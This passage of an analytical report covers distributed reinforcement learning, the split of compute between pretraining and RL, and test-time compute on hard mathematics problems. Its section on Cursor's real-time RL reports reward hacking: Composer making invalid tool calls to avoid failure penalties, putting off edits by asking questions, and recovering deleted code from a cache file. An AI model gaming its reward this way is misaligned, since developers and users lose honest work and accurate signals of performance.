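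A volunteer could cheat, for example by running a smaller model, cutting answers short, or choosing only easy problems. The system therefore assigned problems by a fixed formula and made each machine record a compact fingerprint of the model's internal state every 32 tokens. A trusted checker could recompute the fingerprints up to 100 times faster than the volunteer had generated the text, because it could process all the tokens of a finished answer at once. The system expelled any machine whose submission failed the check. Making the fingerprints slowed generation by only about 1 percent. A developer can thus use machines whose owners it doesn't trust to be honest, provided it is willing to give them the weights.

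INTELLECT-2 improved only slightly on its starting model, QwQ-32B, which had already gone through extensive RL. Its score rose from 76.6 to 78.8 on a 2024 mathematics competition and from 66.1 to 67.8 on a programming benchmark, but fell from 83.4 to 81.5 on following instructions. INTELLECT-2 is good evidence that volunteers can supply usable rollouts, but it only weakly supports the idea that they could help produce a frontier model.

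*ECHO-2* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) focused more on cost. It updated the weights on a few data-center chips and produced the rollouts on RTX 5090 gaming graphics cards, using links that imitated ordinary long-distance connections. The cards passed new weights along in chains, with each machine forwarding pieces of the model before it had received the rest, so the trainer didn't have to send a separate copy to every machine.

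To keep the trainer busy, the fleet has to satisfy the following condition:

κ × T_train ≥ T_bcast + κ × R / μ

The trainer publishes new weights every κ steps. Each step takes T_train seconds and uses R rollouts, the weights take T_bcast seconds to reach the fleet, and the whole fleet produces μ rollouts per second. Suppose a step takes 1,600 seconds, the trainer publishes every second step, and the weights take 1,400 seconds to arrive, all close to values in the experiments. That leaves 1,800 of the 3,200 seconds between versions for producing two steps' worth of rollouts, or 900 seconds per step instead of 1,600. The fleet therefore needs to be almost 1.8 times as fast as it would be if the weights arrived instantly, so a developer can make up for a slow connection by adding chips. The rule is somewhat pessimistic because it ignores the rollouts that machines produce while the new weights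 are arriving.

For a model with 8 billion weights, ECHO-2 reached the same accuracy as a centralised system for 33 to 36 percent less money. Part of this saving arises because Song and colleagues priced data-center chips at Google Cloud's rate of $3.06 an hour and gaming cards at $0.35 an hour on vast.ai, a cheaper marketplace. For a model with 32 billion weights, ECHO-2 with 76 gaming cards cost only 4.6 percent less than a version of Prime Intellect's system that used 10 data-center chips for rollouts. Saving money was harder in this test because the other system already separated rollouts from training and had an ideal local network.

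| | Composer 2 | INTELLECT-2 | ECHO-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | about 1 trillion | 32 billion | 4, 8 and 32 billion |
| Trainer | one large cluster | one trusted cluster | 4 or 8 data-center chips |
| Rollout fleet | serving chips in the US and Europe | volunteers' machines | gaming cards, up to 76 |
| What the trainer sent | deltas | the full model | the full model |
| Result | near the best coding models of March 2026 | slightly better than its starting model | about the same quality as central training, for less |

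Both smaller projects were far from the frontier. ECHO-2's 32-billion-weight run cost $1,826. Beam's main RL run took about 7.1 million GPU-hours, which would have cost several thousand times as much even at a dollar an hour. According to its *INTELLECT 3 Technical Report*, Prime Intellect later scaled up its RL to 512 H200 chips, still only about a twentieth of the number in Beam's run.

Miahi's *RL Post-Training on Macs* is the clearest example of how little equipment a rollout site needs. He produced the rollouts for an 8.3-billion-weight model on 14 Macs in four countries, while a single data-center chip did the training. The model's success rate at answering biomedical questions by searching research papers rose from 29 to 63 percent. A frontier model wouldn't fit on a Mac, so this isn't a practical way around state ownership of clusters. But the obstacle is memory, not the connection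 to the trainer, and commercial data centers already have machines with enough memory.

### Training on customers' sessions

Cursor also trains on real customers' sessions, a method it calls real-time RL. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe it in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor serves a version of Composer and collects billions of tokens from customers' sessions. Software converts the customers' responses into rewards, which the trainer uses to adjust the weights. Cursor then tests the new version for obvious deterioration and, if the results are good, releases it to customers. The cycle takes about five hours, so customers may use several versions of the model in a day.

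The company measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, in which different customers get different versions. The share of the model's edits that stayed in the customer's code rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and the model responded 10.3 percent faster. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. The improvements are modest, but they may add up because the company can repeat the process every day.

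Composer also learned to exploit its rewards, which is known as reward hacking. At first, Cursor threw out any example in which the model had made an invalid request to a tool. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it would probably fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures. Part of the reward also depended on the quality of the model's edits, and Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the customer questions, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The number of edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed and changed the reward.

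Real-time RL can't replace simulated RL. A customer's request produces only one attempt, so the developer has no group of attempts to compare. The signal is so noisy that each update requires a very large batch. Cursor also wants the data to come from the model it is about to update, so the training chips sit idle for long periods while sessions accumulate. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that customers won't use a bad model, so the model has to be good before they can help train it.

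Even so, real-time RL makes it much harder to separate serving from training. When Cursor borrowed idle chips for Composer 2, the chips switched from serving customers to producing rollouts. In real-time RL, the customer's session is the rollout, so the same computation on a serving chip does both. The session becomes part of training only if Cursor keeps the record and later sends it to the trainer.

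### Limits on moving the rollouts

Distance makes rollouts staler, because new weights take longer to arrive. In ECHO-2's tests on a model with 8 billion weights, accuracy stayed within about 5 percent of a synchronous run when rollouts could be up to six steps old, but training diverged when they could be up to 11 steps old. Jaghouar and colleagues found no loss in performance with delays of up to four steps, in a much smaller model. Composer's transfer times show that, with deltas, the network need not add more than about a step of delay. Long tasks are probably a more serious source of staleness, and they cause it even when the fleet is close to the trainer.

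A subtler problem is that the inference servers and the trainer may assign different probabilities to the same token, even when they use identical weights. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A customer would rarely notice the difference, but RL uses those probabilities to decide how far to adjust the weights. The problem is worse in models with many experts. Dzhulgakov gave the example of a model that picks eight of 384 experts for each token. A tiny difference can change which expert comes eighth, and the trainer may then adjust an expert that played no part in the answer.

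Cursor dealt with this by recording which experts the inference servers used and making the trainer use mostly the same ones. It also matched the trainer's number format to the one on the servers. When the trainer used a faster, approximate kind of division for that format, training diverged after about a hundred steps. Jaghouar and colleagues had a similar difficulty and recalculated all the probabilities on their trusted cluster. A developer therefore can't rent just any idle chips to collect rollouts. The operator has to run compatible software, and the developer has to test how closely its results match the trainer's.

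Security may be a stronger reason for a frontier company to keep its rollouts close. Every rollout site needs a complete copy of the weights to run the model. Where the trainer distributes full checkpoints and deltas through shared storage, anyone who can read the storage can rebuild the model. Prime Intellect could give its weights to strangers because it intended to publish them, but a company with a secret model couldn't. Such a company could still use the data centers where it serves its finished models, because they already hold weights worth stealing. The main additional risk would be that a thief gets a newer model, possibly an unreleased one. It isn't clear how much companies worry about this.

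Reflection probably kept Beam's inference chips near the trainer, although there seems to be no public statement of where they were. These chips received each new version of the model, about a terabyte, in 12 seconds. Sending even one copy that fast would take nearly 670 gigabits per second, which is normal inside a cluster but would be unusual between distant sites. The evidence that inference chips can be far from the trainer therefore comes from Composer 2 rather than Beam.

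### Splitting the trainer and pretraining

Researchers have also begun to divide the trainer. Miahi and Belilovsky set up four trainers, each with its own copy of the model, and each made up to eight updates by itself before exchanging the total change with the others. It sent only changes large enough to alter a weight after rounding, and saved the rest for the next exchange. For a model with 7 billion weights, this reduced each trainer's message from 30.5 to 1.77 gigabytes. They estimate that a link of 2.6 gigabits per second, rather than 44, would keep the chips busy 90 percent of the time. Final scores on maths problems were about as good as with the full exchange. But they tried no model larger than this, and in their live runs over the internet they sent weight changes only to the rollout fleet and kept the training chips on fast links. Cassano's view that Composer needed a single training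 cluster is a better guide to what companies can do at large scale.

Pretraining can use the same approach, known as DiLoCo, and can go longer between exchanges because it has no rollouts to become stale. Jaghouar and colleagues wrote in 2025 that such methods can cut communication in pretraining by up to a factor of a hundred, but that communication becomes the bottleneck again as models grow. For a trillion weights at four bytes each, one exchange would send 4 terabytes, which takes about 53 minutes over a 10-gigabit link. The sites would have to train separately for hours at a time or use much faster connections. Sending only the changes that survive rounding would also save less than in RL, because pretraining generally uses higher learning rates. At a rate of 0.0003, a hundred times the one in Miahi and Belilovsky's RL experiments, a single update could change the rounded value of many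 weights smaller than about 0.08. Jiang, speaking in 2026, still listed pretraining as a possible but undemonstrated use of sparse updates. The 2026 evidence for splitting up training is therefore much better for RL than for pretraining. Even if DiLoCo works for frontier pretraining, each site needs a tightly connected cluster to train a full copy of the model. A developer could replace one enormous training facility with several large ones, but not with a scattered serving fleet.

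## Has reinforcement learning replaced pretraining as the source of frontier gains?

RL has not replaced pretraining, but it has become a large source of improvement between one base model and the next. A company with a good base model can use RL to raise the model's scores substantially, particularly in areas such as coding and maths where it can check the answers. The gains still depend on how good the base model is. Cursor has gone unusually far with another company's base model, but it has since started pretraining its own.

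### RL's share of training compute

The first reasoning models used very little RL. DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL to train R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts this at 3.75 percent of pretraining compute. If that percentage compares GPU-hours, pretraining took about 2.7 million. The same paper reports that OpenAI used over ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. These multiples don't show RL's share of training compute, because ten times a very small amount may still be small.

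Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, estimate that Google's post-training for Gemini 2.5 Pro took less than 5 percent as much compute as pretraining. They think Google raised this share for Gemini 3, but that it remained small compared with other large laboratories. For the Chinese developer Qwen, they put the share at around 5 percent in January 2026. Both are analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, so these are outsiders' estimates, and Kourabi and Patel don't specify a unit.

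Cursor reports the highest shares. Its *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) says that the company scaled RL 20 times further than for Composer 1, on the same pretrained model, and that post-training compute "even surpasses the amount used to pretrain the base model". Cursor didn't name the base model or say whether it was counting FLOP, GPU-hours or money. The claim covers all post-training, though RL was presumably most of it.

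Two later disclosures go further. Cursor vice president Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from its base model (The Indian Express, *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks*, 2026). Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes 85 percent of the compute for that model, released in May, to "additional training and RL." Build Fast with AI (2026) describes a company chart that splits the other 15 percent equally between Moonshot's base models Kimi K2 and the later Kimi K2.5, so the total seems to include the original pretraining. If Cursor counted compute the same way for both Composer models, its own training used about 3 times as much as the base model for Composer 2 and 5.7 times as much for Composer 2.5. Some of that compute went into further pretraining on code, but Cursor hasn't said how much.

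| Model | Later training compared with pretraining | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-Zero | 3.75% (RL only) | apparently GPU-hours |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | probably under 5% | unit not stated, analysts' estimate |
| Qwen, early 2026 | about 5% | unit not stated, analysts' estimate |
| Composer 1.5 | over 100% | unit not stated |
| Composer 2 | about 300%, including further pretraining | unit not stated |
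| Composer 2.5 | about 570%, including further pretraining | unit not stated |
| Beam | about 220% (RL only) | GPU-hours |

The units missing from Cursor's comparison matter because Beam's RL run used more than twice the GPU-hours of pretraining but probably fewer FLOP. If Cursor counted chip time or money, RL for Composer 1.5 could have exceeded pretraining by that measure while using far fewer FLOP.

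No reliable figure exists for how the closed frontier models of 2026 split compute between pretraining and later stages. Cursor is a poor guide because Moonshot had already done the expensive pretraining for Cursor's recent models, so Cursor could spend its own budget on the later stages. A company that has to pay for both will probably divide its compute more evenly.

### Most research spending goes on other runs

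The shares above compare parts of the run that produced a finished model, so they leave out the compute developers use for other research and development. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs, including both pretraining and post-training, took 9.6 percent of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

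OpenAI's figure comes from an earlier estimate by Epoch AI, the research institute that published the study. It put OpenAI's R&D compute at about $5 billion in 2024, of which final runs took roughly $500 million. MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared about a year of each company's spending with the models it released one quarter later, since a company pays for a model's development some months before release. To price each final run, they converted its estimated FLOP into money:

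cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. Denain and Wu assumed 15 to 35 percent for pretraining and prices of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, then repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn from these ranges. On the chip they assumed, 10²⁴ FLOP at 25 percent utilisation and $2 an hour would cost about $2.2 million. At 5 percent, a plausible value for RL, the same compute would cost about $11 million. Their cost estimates for RL are especially uncertain because they give its likely utilisation as 5 to 20 percent in the main text but 1 to 10 percent in the appendix.

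MiniMax's share is the least certain of the three because it depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which plausibly cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12 percent, but that figure is too low because the company's total R&D spending still includes research on them.

A scheme that detected only final runs would therefore miss between 77 and 90 percent of these companies' spending on R&D compute. It would miss a somewhat smaller share of the computation, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. If OpenAI's other work achieved half the utilisation of its final runs, those runs would account for about 17.5 percent of the FLOP.

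This may not matter if the state only wants to block a particular large model, because the company can't get the finished weights without the final run. But a run becomes final only when the company decides to release the result. An experiment that goes well can become a product, and a company can use an unreleased model internally without announcing it. The company also learns from experiments on private chips how to use its time on the state's cluster, and Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what works could repeat the result for a fraction of the original cost.

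They looked for signs of such copying. A company that copies should need fewer experiments, so final training runs should take a larger share of its spending. MiniMax fits this pattern, and Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Z.ai, whose share is close to OpenAI's, doesn't clearly fit. The comparison is inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error.

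### Several flagships from one base model

The most striking evidence for RL comes from OpenAI's models. According to Kourabi and Patel, the company built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so all its gains over 18 months came from post-training and more RL. OpenAI doesn't appear to have confirmed this. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier model that OpenAI had pretrained at very large scale and soon withdrew. If both claims are right, OpenAI got a better model from more RL on an old base than from pretraining a much bigger one.

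Post-training includes more than RL, though. Kourabi and Patel write that OpenAI collects data from its RL programmes and feeds it back into mid-training, a stage between pretraining and RL. The newer models also reason for longer before answering, so some of their advantage comes from test-time compute. Kourabi and Patel credit pretraining with significant gains in the same period at Anthropic, xAI and especially Google. They attribute OpenAI's long reliance on GPT-4o partly to pretraining problems, which they say OpenAI has now fixed.

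RL also needs tasks, which are much harder to find than text, so developers have to build most of them. One public project that Kourabi and Patel describe got 21,336 usable tasks from 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub, after discarding those without suitable tests and those that wouldn't run. More than 35 companies sell RL environments, including copies of popular websites at about $20,000 each. Owning the pretraining clusters would give a state no control over who builds or sells these tasks and environments.

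### How little a long rollout teaches

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford argues in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that RL is a very inefficient way to use computation. In pretraining, the model learns from every token of text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, the next token conveys at most about 16 bits of information. Ord puts the figure at about 3 bits once the model has become good at guessing, because the next token is then less of a surprise.

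In RL on a task with a pass-or-fail score, the model may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether it succeeded. The information in that result depends on the probability of success, p:

H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

The information from a rollout reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time. At three successes in sixteen it is about 0.7 bits, and at one in a hundred only 0.08. Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable rollout length for the o1 period. Pretraining on that many tokens would offer about 30,000 bits, compared with at most 1 from the rollout. For tasks that require a model to write a million tokens, the ratio is 3 million to 1. Ord says RL reduces the information available per hour of training by a factor of between a thousand and a million.

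He cautions that the figures are ceilings on what a model could learn, and that it may learn much less from either source. Scores for partial success can convey more than one bit. A bit about whether a program works is also more useful to a programmer than a bit about the wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, though pretraining gives such comments the same weight as other text.

Ord's best guess is that RL has still worked so well because it teaches a model narrow skills in great depth. He recalls that DeepMind had an agent that was superhuman at Go but couldn't play noughts and crosses against a child, whereas pretraining covers almost everything people have written about. He therefore expects RL to greatly improve performance on the tasks developers choose but to produce fewer unplanned abilities.

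Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates that a developer needs 10,000 times as much RL compute to match the gain from 100 times as much inference compute. The estimate is based mainly on two charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), the charts show that 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20 to about 80 percent, while 100 times more RL compute raised it from about 33 to about 66 percent. RL therefore gained roughly half as much for each tenfold increase in compute, and would need four such increases to match two for inference. The estimate is sensitive to small differences in reading the charts, and the four scores quoted here, taken literally, imply a factor of about 4,300 rather than 10,000.

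Ord adds that RL could grow so fast only because it started from so little. At R1-Zero's 3.75 percent, using ten times as much RL would have raised total training compute by about a third. Once RL matches pretraining, using ten times as much multiplies the total by 5.5. If Cursor's claim about Composer 1.5 is right, that model had already passed this point.

Epoch AI agrees that RL often works by letting a model make good use of longer outputs, but doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis of its charts, which show only a few points. A different algorithm can also change the slope. In the study by Khatri and colleagues, the best method improved more than twice as much as GRPO with each tenfold increase in compute, though at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on RL when it was a small part of the total cost.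 Epoch AI adds that RL has enabled models to do some tasks they previously couldn't do with any amount of test-time compute.

Developers can also get more information out of a rollout. Cursor found that a single reward gave Composer 2.5 little information about which of several hundred tool calls had gone wrong. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes inserting a short hint where the model made a mistake, such as a list of the available tools after it called one that didn't exist. The trainer then compared the model's token probabilities with and without the hint, and moved the probabilities without the hint towards those with it. This gives the model a detailed correction for the tokens in that turn. Ord's figure of one bit per rollout therefore fairly describes simple pass-or-fail training, but it describes less and less of what developers do.

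### When RL curves flatten

Khatri and colleagues provide the best public evidence on what happens as RL compute increases. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments, mostly with a model of 8 billion weights that learned to solve maths problems, and measured its success rate on 1,000 problems they had held back. Their results fit an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

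Here R(C) is the success rate after C units of compute, R₀ is the starting rate and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets the steepness. With B equal to 1, the model makes 91 percent of the possible gain by ten times C_mid and 99 percent by a hundred times C_mid, so the last tenfold increase in compute adds only about 8 percent of the possible gain.

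Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted results over the next 50,000. With ScaleRL, their best method, the curve's ceiling was a success rate of 61 percent.

A better method can raise the ceiling. Calculating the model's final output probabilities at higher numerical precision reduced the mismatch between the generation servers and the trainer, which raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. Other popular adjustments mainly helped the model approach the same ceiling faster. Some methods that looked better in small runs did worse in large ones.

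The formula holds for a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems. Khatri and colleagues used more compute by repeating the same 50,000 or so problems. Cursor never trained Composer 2 twice on the same prompt, and when Composer 2.5 began to solve most of its training problems, the company selected and created harder ones. Composer 2.5 had 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor. Cursor says that its own Composer 1.5 kept scoring higher on the company's own coding benchmark as it increased RL. This doesn't contradict the flattening curves, because a developer that keeps adding suitable tasks doesn't stay on one curve.

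Harder tasks create new problems. In one type of task, Cursor deleted a feature from a codebase and rewarded its model, Composer 2.5, for rebuilding it. The model once earned the reward without much programming by recovering part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file.

A larger model also raises the performance ceiling. Khatri and colleagues repeated their experiment on a larger mixture-of-experts model and got substantially better results, and that improvement had to come from pretraining.

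### RL on weaker and stronger base models

Several studies find that the returns to RL depend on the model it starts from. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) concludes that RL scaling depends on how the base model and the training problems interact, as well as on total compute. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size follows a power law in RL compute, so a company with a bigger RL budget will presumably want a bigger model.

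The most direct test, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), used small chess models because varying both stages of training in a large language model would be far too expensive. The researchers trained models of 5 million to 1 billion weights to predict moves in human games, then taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they ran RL on chess puzzles, rewarding a model only if it found every move of the solution. They tried 36 combinations of pretraining and RL.

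Over the range they tested, scores rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of RL compute:

R(C) = R_ref + B × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

R_ref is the score at a reference amount of compute, C_ref, and B is the gain in score from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Shen and colleagues could predict the score after RL from the pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. B was also larger for models pretrained on more games. Longer pretraining therefore gave models a better starting point and made them learn faster from RL.

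They also worked out how to divide a fixed number of FLOP between the two stages. With a small budget, nearly all of it should go to pretraining, because a weak model rarely solves a puzzle and so has little to learn from during RL. As the budget grows, pretraining brings smaller returns and a larger share should go to RL. For the model with 20 million weights, the best share for RL rose from 5 to 32 percent.

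The results changed when the model had sixteen attempts and needed only one to be right. RL then did little for the larger models and sometimes made them slightly worse, while more pretraining often helped. This fits a common view that RL mostly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do occasionally. On hard puzzles, though, RL also led the model to correct moves that had been very unlikely before, along with some incorrect ones.

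Cursor reports a more favorable result for RL with Composer 2, whose average score and best score over several attempts both rose throughout training. Cursor takes this as a sign that RL was increasing the range of problems the model could solve. The chess study used a different task, model size and variety of training problems, so it's hard to say which difference explains the disagreement.

Chess models are tiny and trained only on chess, but Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model with 1 billion weights. They compared versions trained on between 10 and 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. Versions trained on more text improved faster during RL and scored higher after the same amount of it.

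Cursor ran a similar test on a model closer to its product. It took a version of Qwen with 30 billion weights, gave it three different amounts of further pretraining on code, and then gave all three resulting versions the same RL training. The versions with lower loss earned higher rewards. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush presents the link between lower pretraining loss and better RL results as a general finding, though the test covered only three versions.

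### How far Cursor got on borrowed base models

Cursor's models give some idea of how much RL can add to a given base model. Composer 1.5 had 20 times as much RL as Composer 1 on the same base. The score rose from 38.0 to 44.2 on Cursor's own benchmark and from 40.0 to 47.9 on Terminal-Bench, or 5 to 6 points for each tenfold increase in RL. These gains are useful, but continuing them at that rate would soon require more RL than a company could run.

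For Composer 2, Cursor switched its base model to Kimi K2.5 after comparing candidates on how well they predicted Cursor's internal code, what they knew about programming and how much they cost to run. Moonshot said it was proud to have provided the foundation, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 on Cursor's benchmark, and 61.3 after Cursor's further pretraining and RL.

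The improvement was much smaller on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public set of programming problems. Cursor measured 65.1 for Kimi K2.5 and 73.7 for Composer 2, but Moonshot, which developed Kimi K2.5, had reported 73.0 for it. Cursor's own benchmark comes from its engineers' real sessions, the kind of work it trained Composer to do, so the contrast fits Ord's view that RL deepens the skills a developer selects. The evidence is weak, though, because part of the gap between the two Kimi scores comes from differences in the software the companies used for testing.

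Composer 2.5, still built on Kimi K2.5, improved again. It came within a point of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 on both Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Multilingual, although OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 82.7 on Terminal-Bench to Composer's 69.3.

Yet with Composer 2.5, Cursor announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, using ten times as much total compute. In June, The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reported that the model was similar in size to Anthropic's and OpenAI's, was not built on an open model and should handle tasks beyond coding. It may be Grok 4.5, which SpaceXAI released in July and, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), trained alongside Cursor. Cursor had other reasons to leave Kimi, including access to SpaceXAI's enormous cluster and criticism for not mentioning at first that Composer 2 was built on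 a Chinese model. Still, if RL alone could have taken Cursor to the frontier across many subjects, it would have been strange to spend the money on a new pretraining run.

RL therefore both substitutes for pretraining and complements it. A developer can reach a given score with less pretraining and more RL, as the OpenAI and Cursor models suggest and as the chess study measured directly. Better pretraining also increases the gain from each further unit of RL. For a company that already has a strong base model, substitution matters more at first, and the 18 months OpenAI reportedly spent on GPT-4o give a rough idea of how long that can last. The complementary effect grows as suitable tasks become harder to find and each tenfold increase in RL becomes more expensive, until a better base model is worth more than another round of RL on the old one.

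## How much capability can be bought after training?

A company can make a finished model more capable by spending more test-time compute on each question, using the same chips that serve its customers. The gains are large on problems whose answers the company can check and smaller on others. Each further gain takes more compute than the last, and a better-trained model usually gains more from the same amount of compute. The company can also train its next model on the answers that took the most compute, and so can a competitor that collects those answers as a customer.

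### Three ways to spend more on a question

The simplest way to get more capability from a trained model is to let it reason for longer before it answers. With more tokens, it can break a problem into steps, find a mistake and start again. Developers often offer this as a setting, such as the low, medium and high reasoning effort of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. Longer reasoning takes more time and computation.

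A company can also run the model many times on the same question and pick one of the answers. It might test each answer, use a judge model, or take the most common answer. Like rollouts, the attempts can run at the same time on any machines that hold the weights.

Search guided by a checker uses feedback before the work is finished. The model attempts part of the work, a program or a second model evaluates it, and the model continues from whatever looks promising. For example, when a model writes a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, it can repair only the step that the software rejects. This can waste much less computation than starting over each time, but it needs a checker that can judge partial work.

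### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. With p at 2 percent, ten attempts give an 18 percent chance of at least one success, 35 give about an even chance, and 100 give 87 percent. A model that nearly always fails on a single attempt can therefore be fairly reliable for someone who can pay for a hundred. But if p is 1 in 10,000, a hundred attempts give only a 1 percent chance, and an even chance takes about 6,900. Repetition therefore works best when training has already raised p enough to make success likely within a practical number of attempts.

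The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. All of a model's attempts come from the same weights, so if the model lacks an idea that a problem requires, it will probably lack it every time. An average score doesn't show how often this happens. A model that scores 2 percent on a hundred problems might have a 2 percent chance on each, in which case a hundred attempts per problem would solve about 87 of them. Or it might always solve the same two problems and have no chance on the other 98, in which case extra attempts would add nothing.

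Real results fall in between. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro, an older OpenAI model, attempted the same 48 very hard mathematics problems twice. It solved six each time and eight different problems in total. If it had been equally likely to solve every problem, it would have solved about 11 over the two runs. The runs used different software, which should have made the results less alike.

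The formula also assumes that someone can recognise a correct answer. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also 2 percent of the wrong ones. If the model is right 2 percent of the time, only about half of the accepted answers will be correct, and making more attempts won't improve that proportion. There is no proof checker for an essay or a business plan. Taking the most common answer needs no checker, but it works only if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one.

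Reliable checkers can be hard to build even in mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom mention in *FrontierMath Erdős* that an earlier benchmark of open problems lost two problems in July 2026 because the programs for checking solutions weren't accurate enough.

### Sixty-eight open problems

Adamczewski and Bloom avoided this difficulty by accepting only proofs in Lean, which software can check line by line. Their benchmark has 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all open in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose ones that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved them. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. Within those limits, it could reason, run programs, delegate work to copies of itself and test its proof any number of times.

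A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). One solution cost $218 and took 15 hours, and the other cost $247 and took 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. At least on these problems, $300 of test-time compute wasn't enough for the other models to match the best one.

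A pricing error gave Astra nearly double the intended budget, and it solved three problems instead of two. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the test software charged for its tokens at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had really cost $545 to $572. The third solution cost $405, and Epoch AI left it out of the official score. Astra saw the wrong prices too, so it may have planned its work badly. Epoch AI gives the cost of the whole run as roughly $20,000, but at Astra's actual prices it was probably about $37,000.

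Epoch AI then made further attempts, with larger budgets and various changes to the software. Astra eventually solved five of the problems:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
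| 56 others | unsolved | 0 of 172 | |

Astra succeeded in 14 of these 192 attempts, or about 7 percent. With a 7 percent chance on every problem, it would have solved about a dozen problems in three attempts at each. It solved only five because its chances varied so much between problems. It solved two of the five on every attempt and the other three on some attempts.

Three failures on any one problem are weak evidence, since a model with a 2 percent chance of solving it would fail three times in a row 94 percent of the time. The 172 failures together are stronger evidence, because if Astra had had a 2 percent chance on each attempt at those 56 problems, it would have had only about a 3 percent chance of failing every time. Its typical chance was probably below 2 percent, so even a hundred attempts at each problem might well leave most of them unsolved.

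All the attempts cost over $220,000, or $44,000 for each problem solved. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost in the official run at about $10,000 per solution, because each attempt cost $300 and 3 percent succeeded. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because some of the $220,000 was spent on solving the same problems again and on trying out software. Each successful attempt was cheap, and nearly all the money went on attempts that failed.

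These scores may understate what Astra can do in mathematics, because a model can find a correct argument but reach its spending limit before it finishes translating the argument into Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's problems earlier in 2026, the written proof was 18 pages and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines.

By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from a better model and how much from a larger budget.

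### Inference at deployment and inference during training

OpenAI released the first reasoning model in late 2024. Longer reasoning raised its scores on several science and maths tests by about as much as ten times more training compute would have. Leading models now all reason this way, so their scores already include that gain.

Ord wrote *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) when larger pretraining runs were reportedly disappointing their developers. He argues that the consequences of inference scaling depend on whether companies use the extra inference to answer customers or to train better models.

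For the first case, he suggests a rule of thumb:

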